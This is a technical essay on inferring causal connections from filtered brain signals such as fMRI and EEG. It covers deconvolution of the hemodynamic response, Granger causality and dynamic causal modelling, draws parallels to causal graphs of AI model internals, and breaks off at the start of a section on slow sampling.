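# Testing fMRI deconvolution and EEG source inversion against known causes, and what the tests imply for causal graphs of AI internals

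## What does it mean to infer causes from a filtered signal?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electroencephalography (EEG) are standard ways to record the human brain from outside the skull. Neither records neurons directly: fMRI tracks changes in blood supply, and EEG measures voltages on the scalp. Neuroscientists therefore have to infer the neural activity from the recording, and then infer from that activity which brain areas drive which others.

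Researchers who study the insides of AI systems face a related problem. They can read every number a neural network computes, but a single number rarely means much, so they often re-express the numbers as more meaningful signals before drawing a diagram of influences. Some explicitly borrow methods from brain imaging. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies the statistics that imagers use for anatomical wiring and correlated activity to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another.

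### Undoing the filter

Call the hidden activity x and the recording y. One line then covers all of these cases:

y = M(x) + e

Here e is noise and M is the forward model, an equation for how hidden activity produces the recorded signal. Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011), in *Effective connectivity*, point out that every analysis contains such an equation, at least implicitly. An analyst who feeds raw recordings into a causal method assumes that y equals x. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues accept that assumption for electrodes inside the brain but reject it for scalp EEG and fMRI.

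In fMRI, M blurs activity over time. The scanner takes an image every few seconds, and the blood response to a brief burst of neural activity (the hemodynamic response function, or HRF) typically peaks about four seconds after the burst. EEG preserves timing because electric fields reach the scalp with negligible delay, but M mixes activity across space. Each electrode records a weighted sum of many brain sources, and the weights form a matrix called the lead field.

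With neural networks, the analyst introduces the filter after the signal has been recorded. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the activations, the numbers the network computes in between. For a fixed input, nothing in the chain is random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes observing the system as drawing inputs, running the network on them and recording the activations of interest. The researcher records these activations directly, with no instrument in between. The analyst then filters them by rewriting them as a sum of features, which are directions that each supposedly stand for one property or concept. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to do the rewriting. Physics constrains how blood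 and skulls can alter a signal, but nothing comparable constrains the choice of features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that features a person can interpret are not necessarily unique or identifiable, meaning that the data may not single them out.

Correct-then-infer has two steps. The analyst inverts M to estimate x, then infers a graph from the estimate as if it were x itself. The procedure is practical because any method for learning graphs can run on the estimate. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues nevertheless call it suboptimal, because it treats the connections and the forward model as separate problems when the data often tie them together. For example, a lag between two fMRI signals may come from a neural delay between two areas or from a slower blood response in one of them, so a wrong guess about the blood response leads to a wrong arrow in the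 graph. They prefer to fit the connections and the forward model together. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) does this, and compares candidate graphs by how well each accounts for the data. Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, also note that estimating the blood response adds uncertainty to the result, and an ordinary graph method that receives a single best estimate cannot take that uncertainty into account.

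### What an arrow claims

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Changing A here means intervening on it, usually written do(A = a). Someone sets A to a chosen value a, cutting it off from its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system to run as before. In the tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), Butler, Machlanski and colleagues add that the intervention need only be possible in principle. An arrow from A to B can be true even if nobody will ever be able to set A.

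Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a small example that shows how far intervening can differ from observing. Three variables obey

Z₂ = N₂  
Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁  
Z₃ = Z₁ + 5·Z₂ + N₃

where the three N's are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an observer sees that Z₁ equals 1. The best prediction for Z₃ is then 3.5, because a high Z₁ is a sign of a high Z₂, and Z₂ has a large effect on Z₃. Now suppose an experimenter forces Z₁ to equal 1. That tells nobody anything about Z₂, whose average stays at 0, and so Z₃ averages only 1. The observer's 3.5 is a perfectly good forecast, but as an estimate of what Z₁ does to Z₃ it is more than three times too large.

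More data of the same kind will not always help. In the example, the arrow runs from Z₂ to Z₁. If we reverse it, making Z₁ pure noise with variance 2 and Z₂ equal to half of Z₁ plus noise with variance ½, every mean, variance and correlation stays the same. The two models differ only under interventions, since setting Z₁ changes Z₂ in the reversed model but not in the original. Weichwald and Peters name the scarcity of interventional data as one of the two central difficulties for causal work on the brain. The other is finding the right variables, which AI researchers also face when they choose features.

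Neuroscientists call the two sides of this divide functional and effective connectivity. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between signals, such as a correlation between two areas over time. Effective connectivity is the directed influence that one area exerts on another. Friston (2009) wrote in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that "data cannot cause data." Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) make the same point in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, where functional connectivity holds between measurements and effective connectivity holds between the hidden neuronal states that generate them.

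The motive for correct-then-infer is that if causes operate among hidden states, the analyst should recover those states first. Bielczyk and colleagues sort analyses by this step alone. In their scheme, a prediction-based test on raw fMRI signals measures functional connectivity, and the same test on deconvolved signals assesses effective connectivity. That seems too generous. Deconvolution lets the analyst test the right variables, but the test still shows only whether one variable predicts another.

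### Granger causality and its limits

The test in question is usually Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. In the standard version the analyst fits two regressions. One predicts the present value of Y from a weighted sum of Y's past values, and the other adds past values of X. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances:

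F(X→Y) = ln [ error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past ]

If X's past adds nothing, the ratio is 1 and F is 0. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, about 0.69. The analyst computes F(Y→X) separately, so the method can detect influence in both directions. When other series are available, the analyst includes their pasts in both regressions. *Estimation of Granger causality through Artificial Neural Networks* sets out this conditional form, in which F measures only what X's past adds to a prediction that already uses the pasts of Y and the other series.

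Prediction is weaker than causation because, as the Z example illustrates, one variable can carry information about another without acting on it. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues recount that Granger considered better prediction necessary but not sufficient for a causal relation. He spoke of "prima facie" causes and thought only an analyst with "knowledge of the state of the whole universe" could identify true causes. Butler and colleagues make the related point that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution, so a method that uses only the distribution cannot distinguish them without further assumptions.

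Measurement can also distort the result even when there is no hidden cause. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, simulated two sources that drive each other with equal strength. Granger causality came out about equal in both directions, as it should. They then added white noise to the recording of one source, without changing the coupling. The clean source now appeared to be the dominant driver, because the noise had made the other recording a worse predictor.

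Bastos and Schoffelen say the asymmetry is not wrong by Granger's definition. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, defend the measure on similar grounds, arguing that it quantifies a reduction in prediction error and was not designed to recover the coefficients of an underlying mechanism. This defence is reasonable, but it does not justify turning the measured value into an arrow on a causal graph.

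### Three things a test can check

Testing whether correct-then-infer works requires ground truth, meaning sources, features or connections known independently of the method under test. Ground truth is scarce, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) reports that most causal discovery studies in neuroscience rely almost entirely on observational data without it. Tests therefore use special cases, such as simulations, animals with electrodes in the relevant areas, and AI models in which researchers deliberately planted a feature or a circuit. Bielczyk and colleagues point out that a well-known fMRI benchmark simulated its data with DCM's own equations, which makes it hard to use the benchmark to compare DCM fairly with other methods.

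A test can check the forward model by comparing M's predictions with the instrument's recordings when the hidden activity is known. It can check the recovered signal by comparing the estimate of x with the real x. Or it can check the inferred graph by comparing the arrows with known connections or with the effects of interventions. Authors may describe any of these as validation, but a method can pass the first two checks perfectly and still produce a false arrow.

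Take two brain areas, x₁ and x₂, with no connection between them, and another area, h, that nobody records. At every time step h produces a fresh random value with variance 1. The value reaches x₁ one step later and x₂ two steps later, and each of these areas adds independent noise of its own, also with variance 1:

x₁(t) = h(t−1) + noise  
x₂(t) = h(t−2) + noise

The instrument mixes the two areas, roughly as EEG does, so that y₁ = x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and y₂ = 0.5·x₁ + x₂. The analyst knows these weights exactly and the sensors add no noise, so the forward model is correct and solving the two equations gives x₁ and x₂ without error.

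In the Granger test, the past of x₂ does not help predict x₂, because past values of h don't predict later ones, so the error variance stays at 2. But x₁ one step ago contained h(t−2), the value now arriving at x₂. Adding the past of x₁ therefore lowers the error variance to 1.5, and F(x₁→x₂) = ln(2/1.5) ≈ 0.29. In the opposite direction F is 0, because h reaches x₁ first. With enough data, the analyst will confidently draw an arrow from x₁ to x₂, even though forcing x₁ to any value would not change x₂.

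Bastos and Schoffelen simulated a similar arrangement, in which an unrecorded source drives one area at a lag of one step and another at a lag of two, and found the same spurious dominance of the area that receives its input earlier. If the driver h is recorded and included in both regressions above, the error variance for x₂ is 1 with or without x₁, so the false arrow disappears. Most of the methods that Butler and colleagues tabulate assume causal sufficiency, which means that no such driver is missing.

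The checks also give conflicting results in other cases. An estimate that gets the size of x₁ wrong by a factor of ten fails a strict comparison with the real signal but doesn't change F, because rescaling a series doesn't affect how well it predicts. An estimate that reproduces the waveform of x₁ exactly, but two steps late, looks excellent on a plot yet reverses the causal arrow in the example.

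Unrecorded common causes are hard to avoid in the brain. The thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, sends input to many areas of cortex. Bastos and Schoffelen cite a study in which Saalmann and colleagues recorded from the thalamus and two visual areas together. The alpha-band rhythm that the two visual areas shared almost vanished once the analysis accounted for the thalamus. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that the unrecorded confounders in brain data outnumber the measured variables by many orders of magnitude. Better correction for blood flow does not remove these confounders. *Dynamic causal brain circuits during working memory and their functional controllability* modelled regional differences in the blood response together with the causal interactions, but still cautions that unobserved regions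 could have led to wrong connections and that there is no good remedy short of extensive invasive manipulation.

Brains and AI systems differ most in how directly researchers can manipulate them. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues observe that experimenters can use stimuli to set activity mainly in the primary sensory areas, while magnetic stimulation through the skull reaches only superficial cortex and provokes compensating changes elsewhere. In a neural network, researchers can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input. They can also record every activation, but a graph of features can still be incomplete. If the decomposition misses a feature that drives one feature in an early layer and another in a later layer, those two features are in the same position as x₁ and x₂, with layers in place of time steps.

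## How does blood flow distort timing in fMRI, and how is the distortion removed?

The blood response in fMRI is slow, and its delay can differ between regions by more than the time one region takes to influence another. Blood signals can therefore appear in the reverse order of the neural events that caused them. If every region had the same delay, the slow response would do little harm to a causal analysis, because all the signals would arrive equally late.

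### From neurons to the BOLD signal

*Modeling the relationship between neuronal activity and the BOLD signal* outlines the current view that the transmitter glutamate, released at synapses, raises calcium levels in neurons and in astrocytes, the support cells beside them. The calcium triggers the release of substances such as nitric oxide, which widen the small arteries nearby. Physiologists still debate the details.

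Blood flow then rises by a larger fraction than the tissue's oxygen use, as *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* explains. The tissue takes a smaller share of the oxygen passing through, so the blood contains less deoxyhemoglobin (hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen). Deoxyhemoglobin distorts the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the image, so the image brightens when there is less of it. This brightening is the BOLD signal. More blood flow raises the signal, while more oxygen use lowers it. *Variability of the coupling of blood flow and oxygen metabolism responses* (Buxton, Griffeth and colleagues, 2014) treats this opposition as a problem for interpreting BOLD.

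Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM*, write the chain as four equations. Neural activity x drives a signal s that widens the vessels. The other variables are blood flow f, the volume of blood in the veins v, and deoxyhemoglobin content q, each relative to its resting value of 1:

ds/dt = x − κs − γ(f − 1)  
df/dt = s  
τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)  
τ dq/dt = f·E(f)/E₀ − v^(1/α)·q/v

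In the first two equations, activity raises s, s raises the flow, and the raised flow then suppresses s. The third treats the veins as a balloon that swells while more blood enters than leaves. The fourth counts the deoxyhemoglobin arriving minus the amount the blood carries away. E(f) = 1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f) is the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts, and E₀ is that share at rest. The Greek letters are constants for the speed of each process and the stiffness of the veins. A last equation turns q and v into the recorded signal:

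BOLD change = V₀ [k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

V₀ is the fraction of tissue that venous blood occupies at rest, and the k's depend on the scanner settings and the properties of blood.

*Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function, and implications for Granger Causality* (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) lists default values for all the constants. With those values, flow peaks about 2.1 seconds after a brief burst of activity and dips below its resting level after about 6.7 seconds. If flow instead stays 50% above normal, the tissue extracts 29% of the oxygen rather than 40%. Oxygen use rises by only 8%, deoxyhemoglobin falls by 18%, and the BOLD signal rises by about 2.4%.

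Most analysts compress the whole chain into one curve, the HRF, and write

y(t) = h(t) ⊗ x(t) + noise

Here h is the HRF and ⊗ is convolution. Each moment of neural activity produces a copy of h scaled by the amount of activity, and the recording is the sum of these overlapping copies. This assumes that responses add together and that h stays the same over time. The balloon equations don't quite satisfy the first assumption. A 100% rise in flow produces a BOLD change of 4.0%, less than twice the 2.4% above.

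### Slow vessels and fast neurons

*Separating vascular and neuronal effects of age on fMRI BOLD signals* puts the typical peak of the HRF at five to six seconds, followed by an undershoot lasting 20 to 30 seconds. Regions with larger draining veins respond later. *On the distinguishability of HRF models in fMRI* cites reports that the HRF also varies with the scanning session, the task and the person.

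Rangaprakash, Barry and Deshpande (2023), in *The confound of hemodynamic response function variability in human resting-state functional MRI*, estimated HRFs throughout the brain in 47 healthy adults. The time to peak averaged about 5.7 seconds. It differed on average by 13.5% (roughly 0.8 seconds) between two regions in the same person, and by 28.5% (roughly 1.6 seconds) between people. These estimates come from deconvolving resting-state scans, so they depend on that method's assumptions.

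Bailes, Gomez and colleagues (2023) measured the lag more directly in *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing*. They showed 15 people a flickering checkerboard whose contrast rose and fell every 20 seconds, and measured how far the fMRI signal at each point in the primary visual cortex lagged behind the contrast. The lags varied widely even within this one area. The visual part of the thalamus responded earlier than both the fast and the slow points in the cortex.

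Suppose that area A drives area B with a delay of 0.1 seconds. A's HRF peaks 6 seconds after a burst of neural activity, and B's peaks after 5 seconds. If A fires at time 0, B fires at 0.1 seconds. A's BOLD signal then peaks at 6.0 seconds and B's at 5.1, so B appears to lead by 0.9 seconds. An analyst who infers direction from the order of the peaks will wrongly conclude that B drives A. Collecting more scans will not correct this error, because the same wrong order will show up more clearly.

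### Undoing the convolution

The usual way to undo a convolution is to split each signal into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. At each frequency, Y = H·X + noise, where Y, H and X are the transforms of the recording, the HRF and the neural activity. Without noise, dividing Y by H would return X exactly.

When the measurement contains noise, dividing by H returns X plus noise/H. The HRF is a slow, smooth curve, so H is close to zero at the high frequencies that carry fine timing. If H is 0.05 at one of these frequencies, a neural signal of size 1 reaches the scanner with size 0.05, which is half the size of the noise if the noise is 0.1. Dividing by H multiplies both by 20, which restores the signal to 1 but raises the noise to 2.

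Wiener deconvolution replaces plain division with

X̂ = H̄·Y / (|H|² + noise power)

where X̂ is the estimate and H̄ is the complex conjugate of H (for a real number, H itself). The noise power here is 0.1² = 0.01, relative to a signal power of 1. The filter therefore multiplies the recording by 0.05 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 4 instead of 20. The noise comes out at 0.4, and the signal at 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, a fifth of its true size.

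The expected squared error falls from 4 with division to 0.8, but guessing zero at this frequency without using the data would give an error of 1. The filter doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise at this frequency. It turns down the frequencies where the recording is unreliable and keeps the slow ones, where H is large and the signal survives. The resulting estimate of neural activity is smoothed, and it loses much of the detail that would separate a burst at 0 seconds from one at 0.1 seconds.

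The analyst also has to supply the noise power. *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) sets it to 0.1 for the Wiener methods in its comparison. With that value, the filter's gain in the example above would fall to 0.49, and the filter would recover only 2.4% of the signal.

*Hemodynamic Deconvolution Demystified* (Uruñuela, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in terms of time. Two HRFs that start a moment apart overlap almost completely, so many different patterns of neural activity fit a noisy recording about equally well. Every deconvolution method needs an extra assumption to choose among them.

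### Where the HRF comes from

The simplest option is to use one standard curve, the canonical HRF, for every person and region. It combines two gamma functions, one for the main peak and a smaller one for the undershoot. *Pros and Cons of Using the Informed Basis Set* puts the peak five seconds after the stimulus. The method remains popular because it needs no further information about the person or region. The two-stage fMRI methods in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery* all use a single canonical curve. But deconvolving every region with the same curve shifts them all by the same amount, so any difference in delay between regions remains.

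Analysts can address this directly by estimating a separate HRF for each region, but they then have to know when the neurons fired. Electrodes inside the brain can supply that timing, though researchers can rarely place them in people. In a task experiment, analysts usually use the timing of the stimulus instead. They may add terms to the canonical curve that let it shift and widen, or estimate the height of the response at each time point separately. *Beyond the canonical HRF* applies the second method to people watching naturalistic material and finds that response shapes vary across regions. It also notes that the method's greater flexibility makes the estimates more variable.

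The weakness is that neurons fire some time after the stimulus, and this delay can differ between regions. If B fires 0.1 seconds after A, a curve fitted from stimulus onset will include the extra 0.1 seconds in B's HRF. Deconvolution then removes the neural delay along with the vascular one. Bailes and colleagues point out more generally that flexible models cannot show whether a region's early response reflects fast neurons or fast vessels.

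Researchers can get around this by asking people to hold their breath, which changes blood flow throughout the brain without a matching change in neural activity. They can then measure how quickly each region's vessels react. Bailes and colleagues compared these delays with the lags from the checkerboard task. In only 7 of the 15 people were the points in visual cortex that were fast in the task also significantly faster during the breath hold. The researchers suggest that head movement contributed to the mismatch, and that vessels reacting to a held breath lack some of the signals that active neurons send them.

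In a resting-state scan the person has no task, so the analyst knows neither the neural activity nor the HRF. Estimating both from the recording is known as blind deconvolution. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2012), in *A blind deconvolution approach to recover effective connectivity brain networks*, do it by treating large peaks in the BOLD signal as responses to brief, spontaneous neural events. Their procedure has four steps:

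1. Find the times at which the signal peaks above a chosen threshold.
2. Move those times back by a trial lag, to where the neural events might have been.
3. Fit an HRF to the recording from those event times, using the canonical curve and the terms that shift and widen it. Repeat for each lag up to a maximum, and keep the one that leaves the least unexplained signal.
4. Use the fitted HRF, and the noise left over from the fit, in a Wiener filter.

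The best lags clustered between four and six seconds. EBRAINS's *rsHRF* page describes a toolbox that implements the same idea and lets users build the HRF from other sets of curves. Rangaprakash and colleagues report that HRFs estimated with this method in the same people four weeks apart had a reliability of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. They consider that impressive for neuroimaging, but lasting differences in people's HRFs still leave much of the variation between people unexplained.

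A more basic problem, which matters a great deal for causal graphs, is that blind deconvolution can't distinguish a late HRF from late neural events by timing alone. If A's HRF has exactly the canonical shape but starts one second late, the recording is the same as if the HRF were normal and the neural events happened one second later. The method can therefore recover the HRF's delay only if slow responses also have a different shape. They often do, since late responses tend to be wide as well. Bailes and colleagues found that resting-state signals could help sort points in the visual system into fast and slow groups, but predicted the exact timing poorly, accounting for only about a tenth of its variation.

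Wu and colleagues tested their deconvolution method on simulated data from a network of 50 regions. Granger analysis of the raw signals found 20% of the true connections and correctly left out 88% of the absent ones. Deconvolving the signals first raised these figures to 30% and 94%, but the analysis still missed 70% of the true connections.

Newer work replaces parts of this procedure with trained networks. *CausalMamba* (2025) uses a network to choose an HRF for each region, whose peak must fall between four and eight seconds. *Learned Hemodynamic Coupling Inference in Resting-State Functional MRI* (2026) estimates an HRF that varies across each person's brain, and reports that this makes correlations between regions more reproducible. The method needs a simulator of neural signals, blood responses and noise, which now supplies the prior knowledge. The paper describes extending the method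 to directed connections as non-trivial.

### Assuming that neural events are rare

Sparsity-based methods add a different kind of assumption, about the neural activity itself. Uruñuela and colleagues explain two of them. Paradigm free mapping looks for the activity x that minimises

½ ‖y − Hx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

H is now a matrix that performs the convolution with the HRF, and the first term measures how badly the estimate fits the recording. The second term sums the absolute values of the entries in x, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Wiener deconvolution amounts to a similar trade-off with squares instead of absolute values.

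The change has a large effect on timing. A single event of size 1 has a penalty of 1 under either method. If the analyst splits it into two events of size ½ at neighbouring moments, the squared penalty falls to ½ but the absolute penalty stays at 1. The squared penalty therefore favours spreading activity over time, while the absolute penalty allows a solution with a few sharp spikes.

Total activation, the other method, applies the penalty to changes in the activity instead of the activity itself. This favours blocks, in which a region switches on, stays at a steady level and switches off again. Uruñuela and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent when both assume spikes or both assume blocks, so choosing between them means choosing which pattern better describes how neurons behave.

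Neither assumption supplies the HRF, so in the standard form the analyst still fixes it in advance. If the chosen HRF is wrong, the sparse solution will have sharp events at the wrong times. This can mislead more easily than a Wiener estimate, because a sharp spike looks like a precise measurement.

### Fitting the vessels and the connections together

In dynamic causal modelling, the analyst writes down how the regions influence one another, attaches a blood-flow model to each, and adjusts everything at once until the predicted BOLD signals match the recorded ones. In the version that Stephan and colleagues use, the neural part is

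dx/dt = (A + u₁B₁ + u₂B₂ + …) x + Cu

The vector x holds the activity of each region, and u holds the known experimental inputs, such as a picture on a screen. The matrix A contains the connection strengths, each B describes how one input changes those strengths, and C specifies which regions the inputs reach directly. Each region's activity then passes through the balloon equations above. *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, which tested the approach in epileptic rats, also fits each region's blood-flow constants with a biophysical model.

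The analyst fits the model using Bayesian inference. The priors for the blood-flow constants come from earlier measurements, and the priors for the connections favour values near zero. *A primer on Variational Laplace (VL)* describes candidate graphs as versions of the model with some connections free to vary and others fixed at zero. To compare two graphs, the analyst fits both and approximates the evidence for each, which is the probability of the data under that graph averaged over the parameter values that the priors allow.

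In the example of A and B, B may peak early because it drives A, or only because A's vessels are slow. Joint fitting can compare these explanations, and which one fits better depends on the shapes of the two responses and the priors on the blood-flow constants.

But *Assessing parameter identifiability for dynamic causal modeling of fMRI data* notes that DCM users specify in advance where the stimuli enter the network. This choice can determine the direction of an arrow almost by itself. If the analyst specifies that the stimulus reaches only A, and B starts at rest, then B can become active in the model only through a connection from A. A good fit will include that arrow regardless of the order of the BOLD peaks. Whether the arrow is right depends on whether the stimulus really reaches B only through A.

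The blood-flow model is also uncertain. Stephan and colleagues compared eight versions of the final BOLD equation on recordings from the visual areas of 12 people. Published values for one constant in the equation, the ratio of the signal from inside the vessels to the signal from outside, ranged from 0.4 to 1.43. The best version let this ratio differ between regions and kept the equation nonlinear. The comparison is evidence about which equation best predicts the recordings, but it could not test whether a better equation gives a more accurate causal graph, because nobody knew the true neural connections.

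Some versions of DCM return to a fixed blood response. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) uses the canonical HRF with all its constants fixed. It tests three kinds of model error and treats a wrong blood response as the most important, since the true process is unknown. With the response fixed, joint fitting still shares information between the connections and the data, but it can no longer attribute an early peak to blood vessels that respond quickly.

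### How a wrong HRF reaches the graph

Leaving noise aside, deconvolving with the wrong curve gives X multiplied by the ratio of the true H to the assumed one. This ratio acts as a leftover filter on the neural activity, and each region has its own. When the true and assumed curves differ only in delay, the filter is a shift in time. The table shows how this shift affects the arrow between A and B when both areas have HRFs of the same shape. Times are in seconds after A fires.

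| Assumed HRF peaks (A, B) | Recovered burst in A | Recovered burst in B | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 and 5.0 (correct) | 0.0 | 0.1 | A first |
| 5.5 and 5.5 (one curve for both) | 0.5 | −0.4 | B first by 0.9 |
| 6.0 and 5.1 (B's neural delay included in its HRF) | 0.0 | 0.0 | Simultaneous |
| 5.8 and 5.0 (A's peak wrong by 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | B first by 0.1 |

In the last row, the analyst has removed most of the difference between the two regions' delays and still gets the order wrong. To get the order right, the analyst must estimate that difference with an error smaller than the neural delay, here 0.1 seconds. In the data of Rangaprakash and colleagues, the typical difference between regions is about eight times this neural delay. Deconvolution also usually returns one value per scanner image, so if the scanner takes an image every two seconds, both bursts may fall in the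 same interval.

A Granger test uses more than the order of two peaks, and in theory some kinds of filtering cannot create an influence where none exists. Novelli and colleagues apply this result to the HRF. Real vascular delays can still produce very stable patterns. In *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) ran Granger tests on undeconvolved scans from 1,240 people. The inferred influences were highly reproducible between two halves of the sample, and they tended to run in the direction of blood flow, from regions near the arteries that supply the brain towards regions near the large veins that drain it. Webb and colleagues regard this as a separate problem from regional differences in the HRF, so correcting each region's HRF may not remove it. Reproducibility is also weak evidence for a causal graph, because people share the layout of their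 blood vessels.

Wrong HRFs can affect undirected connections too. Rangaprakash and colleagues compared women and men with and without deconvolution, and the statistics for sex differences changed by a median of 15.4%. Three connections appeared to differ before deconvolution, and the researchers classify all three as false positives, which assumes that the deconvolved result is correct. The comparison shows that the choice of HRF can change a finding, but deciding which result is closer to the truth requires recording the neurons themselves.

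## Can fMRI show direction without removing the blood-flow response?

Putting events 0.1 seconds apart in the right order requires a very accurate estimate of each region's blood response, so a causal test that didn't need one would be valuable. Some researchers argue that Granger causality is such a test. Barnett and Seth (2011), in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, showed that passing each series through an invertible filter leaves the Granger measure F unchanged. Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) applied this idea to fMRI and found, in theory and in simulations, that many changes in the blood response, including its time to peak, had little effect on Granger results, but slow sampling badly degraded them. Solo (2015), in *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures*, agrees about sampling but argues that the blood response can also make the test fail, because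 it may lack the right kind of inverse.

### Why filtering can leave the test unchanged

A filter is minimum-phase if it is causal (its output depends only on present and past input) and stable (a bounded input never produces an unbounded output), and its inverse is causal and stable too. For example, suppose that neural activity x produces the recording

y(t) = x(t) + 0.5·x(t−1)

Rearranging this and substituting repeatedly gives

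x(t) = y(t) − 0.5·y(t−1) + 0.25·y(t−2) − …

The weights shrink, so present and past recordings are enough to calculate x. If every region has this kind of filter, the past recordings contain the same information as the past neural activity.

The prediction errors also match, because 0.5·x(t−1) is already known when the analyst predicts y(t), and only x(t) is uncertain. Rescaling a series does not change F. So if F is 0 for the neural signals, it is also 0 for the recordings, and the filter creates no false arrow.

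Swapping the two weights gives y(t) = 0.5·x(t) + x(t−1). The causal inverse becomes x(t) = 2y(t) − 4y(t−1) + 8y(t−2) − …, and its weights grow without limit. A stable inverse exists, but it needs future values of y. We can therefore no longer recover the activity up to time t from the recordings up to time t, even though this filter changes the strength of every frequency exactly as the first one did. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, acknowledge that their 2011 paper overlooked the need for a stable inverse and credit Solo with pointing it out.

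A pure delay is the simplest filter that fails. Solo gives the example of two random series that are correlated at each moment but whose pasts predict nothing. If the second series is recorded one step late, the past of the first predicts it. When half of the second series' variance comes from the first, F rises from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69. Solo proves that filters that are not minimum-phase generally change F, unless they depart from minimum phase in the same way in every region, as when all the recordings are equally late.

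This is why the theorem can hold even though slow vessels can reverse the order of two BOLD peaks. If region A's HRF peaks late because it rises slowly from the moment the neurons fire, the first faint rise already carries information about A. A Granger test can in principle use that information, whatever the order of the peaks. If A's HRF starts late, that early information is missing and the test can give the wrong result.

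In practice the regression needs many past values to use the early rise. Barnett and Seth found that filtering often changes Granger results for this reason. In *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013) simulated neural signals for which the regression needed only one past value. After they convolved the signals with an HRF, it needed 15 to 17.

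The theorem also implies that exact deconvolution should leave F unchanged if the HRF is minimum-phase, because the HRF's inverse is then minimum-phase too. The Wiener filter is not minimum-phase, because it uses recordings from after time t to estimate the activity at time t. If the filter differs between regions, it can change the Granger result by itself.

### Is the blood response minimum-phase?

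Novelli and colleagues examined this in 2023 for the canonical HRF and two biophysical models: the balloon model of Stephan and colleagues, and a model by Havlicek and colleagues in which veins at first resist swelling. In *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*, Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025) added a model by Drysdale and colleagues that treats the cortex as porous, elastic tissue. They linearised the balloon-type models, replacing each curved relationship with a straight line near the resting state.

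A linearised model acts as a filter, and its transfer function H(s) is a ratio of two polynomials that describes how the filter treats each frequency. The poles are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and the zeros are those that make the numerator zero. If every pole has a negative real part, the response to a brief input dies away and the filter is stable. The inverse filter has the transfer function 1/H(s), so the zeros of H(s) become its poles. A minimum-phase filter is stable and has a stable inverse, so its zeros must have negative real parts too.

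In the Stephan model, all four poles pass the test, but the single zero passes only when ε, the ratio of the signal from inside the vessels to the signal from outside, is above 1.27. Published values of ε lie on both sides of that threshold. The 2023 version gave the DCM prior for ε as 1, which fails the test. The 2025 version corrects this to a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1.28. That mean is just above the threshold, but about 63% of the distribution lies below it, where the zero fails.

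Novelli and colleagues expect little harm in practice because the curves for ε = 1 and ε = 1.28 look almost the same, but they leave simulations to future work. Their formula gives reason for more caution. With ε at 1 and blood taking 2 seconds to pass through the veins, the zero lies at about +7. For slow signals, this affects timing as much as adding a delay of about 2/7 of a second (0.28 seconds) to a minimum-phase response. Such a delay is hard to see on a curve that lasts 20 seconds. If only one of two regions had it, the difference would be nearly three times the 0.1-second neural delay in the example of A and B.

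The other models are more favourable. The Drysdale model passes when ε is above 0.9, and the Havlicek model passes when ε or the transit time is large enough. The canonical HRF passed at every setting the researchers tried. The parameter values that fail are the ones that make the BOLD signal dip briefly before it rises. Researchers still dispute whether this initial dip is real. Few studies at ordinary field strengths have reported it, though it may be clearer at higher ones. A response with a delayed start would also fail, but noise makes a true delay hard to distinguish from a slow rise.

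Solo reached the opposite conclusion about a similar curve, a standard HRF for the motor cortex, because it had one zero on the wrong side for minimum phase. But Solo treats the HRF as a list of sampled values, whereas Novelli and colleagues treat it as a continuous curve. Solo's curve also passes the continuous test, so the bad zero comes from the sampling. Barnett and Seth warn that sampling can make a process lose its minimum-phase property, so part of the dispute about blood flow is about sampling.

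Nobody can confirm the condition for a particular brain without learning something about its blood response. Novelli and colleagues suggest looking for dips or late starts in estimated HRFs, or fitting the HRF parameters with a version of DCM. Both methods require estimating the blood response, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What slow sampling does to an arrow

Even a perfect blood response would leave the gap between images. Suppose that x drives y, with one time step equal to 0.1 seconds:

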